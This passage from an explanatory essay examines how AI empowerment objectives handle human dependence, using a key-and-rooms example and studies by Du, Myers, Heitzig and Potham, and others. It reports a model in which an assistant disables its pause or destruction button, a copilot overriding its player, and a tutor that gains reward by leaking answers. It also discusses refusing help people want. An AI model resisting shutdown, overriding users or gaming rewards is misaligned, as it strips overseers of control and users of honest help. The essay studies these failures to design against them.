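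Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have already made doctors worse at unassisted examinations in some of those trials, which would make AI look better than it is. If this effect accounted for the full 6 points, the true gain would be only 2 points, and the hospital would need to use AI for more than 75% of its patients. Zhou thinks the suggestion is hard to support without examining each trial more closely. The figures also come from different countries and patients, so the calculation is only an illustration.

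The same loss can matter more for a learner. Liu and colleagues point out that adults can leave fractions to a calculator, but a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra. None of the experiments followed people long enough to see such effects. The experiments also measured narrow skills, each on its own scale, so their results can't be used to set the numbers in the invented model of skill and control.

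Some skills remain important even if people never lose access to the assistant, because they need those skills to check its work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the gap between people with and without AI was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because those without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. A programmer who can't find the mistakes in an assistant's code relies on the assistant being correct as well as available.

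## How empowerment objectives treat dependence, and how they could be changed

Researchers who want AI assistants to empower people measure empowerment in different ways, and the measure affects which kind of help an assistant chooses. For a resident who has no keys, the assistant might cut a set or keep opening doors for years. In their basic form, four of the main measures don't explicitly reward what a person could do without the assistant.

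### Measuring spread instead of control

Channel capacity takes a long time to compute, so Du and colleagues used a shortcut when they moved from simulated people to real ones. Their assistant simulates ten random sequences of moves from the present state and calculates the variance of the end positions, a measure of how far apart they are. The assistant earns more reward for states with higher variance.

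Spread is only a rough substitute for control. Suppose the eight rooms are numbered 1 to 8 along a corridor, and a resident with keys chooses among them at random. The variance of the room number is 5.25. If the resident instead has eight buttons that each lead to a random room, the variance is still 5.25, but the resident has 0 bits of empowerment. If the resident can reach only rooms 1 and 8, the variance rises to 12.25, even though they have lost access to six rooms. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut works only if chance plays a small part and affects every state equally.

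The variance also doesn't show whose actions produced it. Du and colleagues tested their assistant in Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. The player and an AI copilot controlled the same craft, so the variance measured what the two could do together. Twenty people landed 33% of the time with a copilot that received the extra reward and 17% of the time with one that did not. The better copilot mostly kept the craft steady, which made it easier to steer. But when the researchers gave the variance too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover instead of landing. The better copilot also landed 9.7% of the time with a simulated player that did nothing.

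The people in this study played 25 practice games alone before they had a copilot, but played none alone afterwards. So the results don't show whether the help made them better or worse at landing the craft themselves.

### Influence while the assistant is there

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proposed a measure called effective empowerment:

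$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, I(A_t; S^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here *π_H* is how the person behaves and *π_R* is how the assistant behaves. *A_t* is the person's action at step *t*, and *S⁺* is the state of the world a random number of steps later. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

Unlike channel capacity, which depends on what people could do, effective empowerment depends on what they actually do. For a single choice of room, a resident who goes to all eight rooms equally often has 3 bits. One who goes to the kitchen 93% of the time and to each other room 1% of the time has only about 0.56 bits, even if they can enter every room. Low effective empowerment can therefore reflect settled habits rather than a lack of control. Myers and colleagues point out a related risk. Parents have fewer choices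 of where to go on holiday, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment might hinder people from having children, which nobody wants.

One assistant was tested in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In one kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. By following its partner's lead, the assistant gave the partner's choice more influence. The assistant supplied part of that influence, so the partner would lose that part if the assistant left, even though the behavior looks like good support for autonomy.

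Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, high effective empowerment guarantees that people achieve a minimum amount of what they want. The guarantee covers what people achieve with the assistant, not what they could achieve alone. The partner in Overcooked was a computer program, and the researchers ran no tests with real people.

### Completing what is predictable

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* adapts the idea to assistants that suggest computer code. Its method, called Empower, takes an existing program, picks a point in it, and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of text is. The assistant then learns to suggest the longest stretch that is predictable enough, and to stop there:

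$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{p}(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\}$$

A token is a word or part of a word, and *η* sets how much uncertainty the method tolerates. The reasoning is that a programmer gains little influence by typing predictable text, because it carries little information about what the program will become. The assistant should therefore write the routine part and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

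The threshold was strict in simulations, where *η* was 0.32 and a suggestion needed a probability of at least 80%. It was looser in a study with 18 programmers, where *η* was 4 and a suggestion needed a probability above 1 in 16. Even then, the probability covered the whole suggestion, so the tokens in a 20-token suggestion had to be about 87% likely on average. Most of the programmers (78%) preferred this assistant to one that suggested up to 20 tokens at a time, and the programmers deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

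Self-determination theory gives some support to this design, since the person keeps the decisions and hands over the typing. But code that a language model can easily predict, such as a loop any experienced programmer could write without thinking, may be what a beginner needs to practise. Some unpredictable text is also unimportant, such as the name of a variable. The mathematics behind Empower shows only that unpredictability sets an upper limit on a person's influence, so a surprising choice can still have almost no effect.

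The programmers worked alone for 25 minutes at the start, then spent 15 minutes with each assistant. A second session alone, with a new problem, would have been a removal test.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead of information. For each goal *g* that a person might have, they calculate how well the person could attain it from the present state *s*:

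$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ is already attained} \\ \gamma_h \, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim s,\, \pi_h(g),\, \pi_{-h},\, \pi_r}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the world reaches a final state without the person attaining the goal, *C* is 0. Otherwise, *C* is roughly the probability that the person will attain the goal, discounted by a factor of *γ_h* for each step of delay. The average over possible next states *s'* depends on how the person acts when pursuing the goal, *π_h(g)*, what other people do, *π₋ₕ*, and what the assistant does, *π_r*.

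The assistant's help enters through *π_r*. If it will open room 5 on request, the resident's chance of getting into room 5 rises just as it would if they had a key. A person's power is then

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham suggest setting *ζ* to 2, so that reliable attainment counts for more. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of two goals they choose has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone with an even chance of attaining whichever of four goals they choose has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

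Unlike channel capacity, this measure can account for people's mistakes. Suppose a resident has all the keys but finds the right one in time on only half of their attempts to enter another room. They have log₂(1 + 7 × 0.25) = 1.46 bits, because they are already in one room and have an even chance of reaching each of the other seven. Teaching them to recognize the keys would raise this to 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to teach useful skills, though they offer this as an intuition and not a proof. But opening the doors for the resident would also give them 3 bits, so the basic measure gives no reason to prefer teaching.

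Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, so the person could get through without further help. The robot didn't have to choose between a lasting solution and one the person would have to keep requesting, so the experiment doesn't show which the robot would pick.

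### Why the assistant would bind itself

Suppose an assistant plans to drive someone home from a concert at eleven but hasn't told them. They may leave early to catch the last bus. If the assistant commits to the lift in advance, they can stay to the end, even though the assistant was going to drive them anyway.

Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that an assistant that fully maximizes people's power, and can make binding commitments, does at least as well by committing to the behaviour it would have chosen without commitments. The proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person who treats anything the assistant hasn't ruled out as possible. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would have no such reason to commit, because channel capacity doesn't depend on what people believe.

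Commitments make dependence safer. The residents in Schulz's study who knew when visitors would come did as well as those who chose the times, and an assistant bound by commitments would be predictable in the same way. But commitments can also encourage dependence, since someone who is sure of a lift may never learn the bus routes. An assistant also can't stop its developer from changing its behaviour, so the developer would have to make the commitment too.

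### Dependence and the pause button

A pause button gives people power over an assistant, but pausing the assistant takes away its help. Heitzig and Potham study this conflict in a simple model. A person has *y* bits of power while the assistant is running and *x* bits while it is paused. A working pause button adds one bit, because the person can then decide whether the assistant runs. The assistant expects the person to pause it with probability *p* at each step. It can disable the pause button. It can also disable a second button that would destroy it, and usually does, because destruction would end its help for good.

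In this model, the assistant leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use it too often or to lose too much power without its help. For large *x* and *y*, Heitzig and Potham give the approximate condition *γp*(*y* - *x*) < 1, where *γ* is the assistant's discount factor. In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits with the assistant and 90 without it, and *γ* is 0.99, so the assistant allows pausing if *p* is below about 1 in 11.

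The real condition may be much stricter. The proof values each state by raising the number of bits to a negative power, but the objective that Heitzig and Potham define uses 2 raised to minus the number of bits. With that formula, and with the objective's other weights set to 1, the condition becomes

$$\gamma p \left(2^{\,y-x} - 1\right) < 1$$

For the same gap of 10 bits, the assistant would now allow pausing only if *p* were below about 1 in 1,000. In the eight-room building, a resident with keys loses nothing during a pause, so the assistant has no reason to disable the button. A resident without keys loses 3 bits, so the assistant would leave the button working only if *p* were below about 14%. An assistant of this kind therefore has more reason to stop people from pausing it when they depend on it more heavily.

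Organizations can face the same problem even when nobody has disabled anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization may have the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI system, yet keep it running because there is no workable alternative. It suggests independent backup systems, staff who keep the necessary expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. In the pause-button model, these measures would raise *x*, so the organization would lose less by pausing.

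### Assuming that the assistant will fail

To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham propose making the assistant plan as if it might stop working. At each step, its model of the world would include a chance that it becomes unable to help, temporarily or for good. The assistant would then get less credit for control that people have only with its help.

The effect is easy to calculate for the eight rooms, using one step and no discounting. The resident is already in one room, so its probability is 1. If help fails with probability *ε*, the probability of reaching each of the other seven is 1 - *ε*:

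$$I = \log_2\left(1 + 7(1-\varepsilon)^2\right)$$

| How the resident gets into the rooms | Power |
|---|---|
| Own keys | 3 bits |
| Help that fails 1% of the time | 2.97 bits |
| Help that fails 10% of the time | 2.74 bits |
| Help that fails half the time | 1.46 bits |
| Help that always fails | 0 bits |

The penalty is small when help is reliable. An assistant that failed 1% of the time would gain almost nothing by cutting keys, and if cutting them took any time, it might just keep opening the doors.

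A longer calculation can give a much larger penalty, because the full objective puts a lot of weight on times when people have little power. For one person, with the weights again set to 1, long-term power is

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, 2^{-I_t}\right]$$

A day with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, while a day with 3 bits adds only 1/8. Suppose the assistant has a 2% chance of failing each day, and each day counts 1% less than the day before. Compared with a resident who has keys, a resident who relies on the assistant falls short by the following amounts:

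| What happens after a failure | Shortfall in long-term power |
|---|---|
| Help is back the next day | 0.05 bits |
| Help has an even chance of returning each day | 0.38 bits |
| Help never returns | 2.50 bits |

The daily chance of failure is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from how long the resident has to manage without help. An assistant would have a strong reason to cut keys if it planned for permanent failure, but a weak one if it planned only for brief interruptions. Designers would therefore have to choose the length of the imagined failures as carefully as their frequency.

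Heitzig and Potham also suggest assuming a small chance that the assistant becomes corrupt and starts to reduce people's power. A resident with keys is protected if the assistant stops working, but not if it can change the locks. An assistant that planned for its own corruption would therefore have a reason to avoid controlling the locks. Since designers would choose this probability rather than estimate it, the objective could penalize a power to interfere even if nobody was likely to use it, which would bring it closer to Pettit's view of freedom.

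Neither assumption makes the objective measure how competent people feel. A resident who learns to make keys and one who receives a finished set both have 3 bits of empowerment. If self-determination theory is right, the first resident may gain a satisfaction that the second does not, and the objective would omit it at any assumed failure rate.

### Scoring people without the assistant

A more direct change would be to add a removal test, which rewards the assistant for what people can do after it is removed. Liu and colleagues argue that AI systems optimized for immediate helpfulness may undermine their users' long-term abilities. The test would make those abilities part of the objective.

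The test works badly as the only objective. In the eight rooms, an assistant that opens doors on request and one that refuses to help would both score 0 bits, because in either case the resident is stuck after the assistant leaves. An objective that averages the resident's power with and without the assistant would distinguish them:

| What the assistant does | With the assistant | Without it | Average |
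|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Opens doors on request | 3 bits | 0 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Cuts a set of keys | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The two parts don't need equal weight. Life without the assistant should count for more if the person is likely to lose the assistant, or if losing it would be disastrous.

In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a driving assistant that similarly aims to help learners perform well with it and get better at driving without it. For each situation, the assistant estimates how much better the learner would do with help than alone. A large gap suggests that the learner can't manage yet but could with some support. If the gap is small, the situation is probably too easy or too hard to teach much. A large gap is therefore a sign both of dependence and of where teaching might help most.

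The assistant then guides the learner towards situations with large gaps, as long as performance stays reasonably good. A racing driver who takes corners well but can't recover after drifting wide would get more practice at recovering. The assistant also steers less in these situations, so drivers can tell which results come from their own actions.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this with 60 people on parallel parking and racing in a driving simulator. In the best result, people's unassisted driving improved seven times as much as it did with a standard assistant that blends its steering with the driver's. People trained with the method also had half as many collisions as those who practised alone. In Lunar Lander, simulated learners who used the method became better at landing alone than those who never had help. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) uses a similar idea to plan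 coaching, concentrating on skills that a student can so far perform only with assistance.

This approach gives up much of the appeal of empowerment, which was that an assistant maximizing it was supposed to help people without knowing their goals. The driving assistant needs to know what good driving is and have an expert driving program to draw on. Nobody can keep every skill in practice, so an assistant that protects skills has to find out which ones the person wants to keep.

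### Rewarding teaching

An assistant can also pass a removal test without teaching anything. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained an AI mathematics tutor with simulated students, which were also language models. The tutor's reward increased with how often the student solved a problem after their conversation, and was reduced if other language models judged that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly.

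| Size of the penalty | Gain in problems solved | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 percentage points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 percentage points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 percentage points | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 percentage points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor got the best test results by telling the student the solution in most conversations. The student was then tested on the same problem with the conversation still available, so it could repeat what the tutor had written. This is causal Goodhart again, because the tutor raised the score in a way that doesn't require the student to learn. A better test would give the student a new problem some days later, without the conversation.

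The penalty reduced the leaks, but it depends on judges who can recognize good teaching. A tutor might learn to satisfy the judges in ways that don't help students. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) uses an even shorter test, rewarding a tutor when a simulated student's next reply is correct. The paper calls for further work with real students, who forget things and get bored.

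Holding back answers may also achieve less than designers hope. In the Turkish classroom experiment, a tutor that gave hints prevented a loss on the exam but did not improve results over working without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that what people ask for also affects how much thinking they hand over. It suggests helping them make that choice well, for example by asking for guided help when they need it. This would leave the decision with the user, whereas a tutor that refuses to give answers makes it for them.

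### Handing over tools and rights

For many tasks, the simplest way to reduce dependence is to give people something they can keep. An assistant that writes a program to sort someone's accounts can leave them the program and instructions for running it. It can also cut keys for them, save the translated documents, or put a bank account in their name. The person doesn't have to learn much, and the assistant would get full credit on a removal test. The Swedish lottery study gives some reason to expect that lasting resources benefit people even when they are unearned.

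Legal rights, such as a right to a notice period, can also give some protection to a person who needs the assistant's continued help. An objective based on attainable goals could count these rights, because they affect what the person can do after the developer withdraws the service.

Transfers have limits, since an assistant can't hand over fluency in a language or the ability to notice a mistake in a contract. Tools also need repair, and a person who doesn't understand the accounting program may be stuck when the tax rules change. Some tools are dangerous. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to provide one only if it believes the person most probably won't use it to hurt themselves, and to be more cautious still if the person could hurt others. An assistant meant to increase people's power could therefore decide to withhold some of it.

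### When people want the help

All the changes that favour unaided ability could lead an assistant to refuse help that someone wants. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) found that people using a robot arm preferred its assistance to doing the tasks alone. The paper also warns that once people trust the robot to recognize a task, they may stop using the joystick and rely on the robot entirely. They may simply have found an easier way to do something most people don't want to practise, such as getting a cup off a shelf, though a designer could treat their reliance as a problem to prevent.

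Deci and Ryan count pushing people into independence as a form of control, which is a strong reason not to let the assistant decide by itself. But people's immediate wishes aren't always a good guide either. The Turkish students didn't notice that they had learned less, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval than usual to conversations that risked disempowering them. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to offer lessons, explain what the person may lose by declining, and then do as they ask. Someone who wants to learn French could also tell it in advance to refuse translations during the week. The refusal would follow the user's own rule, as in Pettit's example of the locked alcohol cupboard. Children are a harder case, because they can't yet judge which skills they will need, and parents and teachers already make many of these decisions for them.

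Some disabled people can't gain certain kinds of control through practice. If a resident can't turn a key, lessons in using keys would waste their time, and an assistant scored only on the removal test would have no reason to open a door for them. Designers already have such people in mind, since Du and colleagues list prosthetics and robots for the care of older people among the possible uses of their method. The long-term calculation suggests that quick repairs and a spare assistant would protect these residents better. The shortfall was large only when help never returned, so these measures would remove most of it without requiring residents to manage alone.

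People who aren't disabled also depend on things they couldn't replace. Few could grow their own food or make a pair of glasses, and an objective that penalized all such reliance would penalize most of modern life. A removal test therefore needs a sensible rule about what to remove. If it removes one company's assistant and leaves everything else, including rival assistants, it measures how much the person depends on that company. Someone who could switch to a rival within an hour would lose very little. But if all the assistants run in the same data centre, one fire could stop them together, and removing only one would make the person look much safer than they are.
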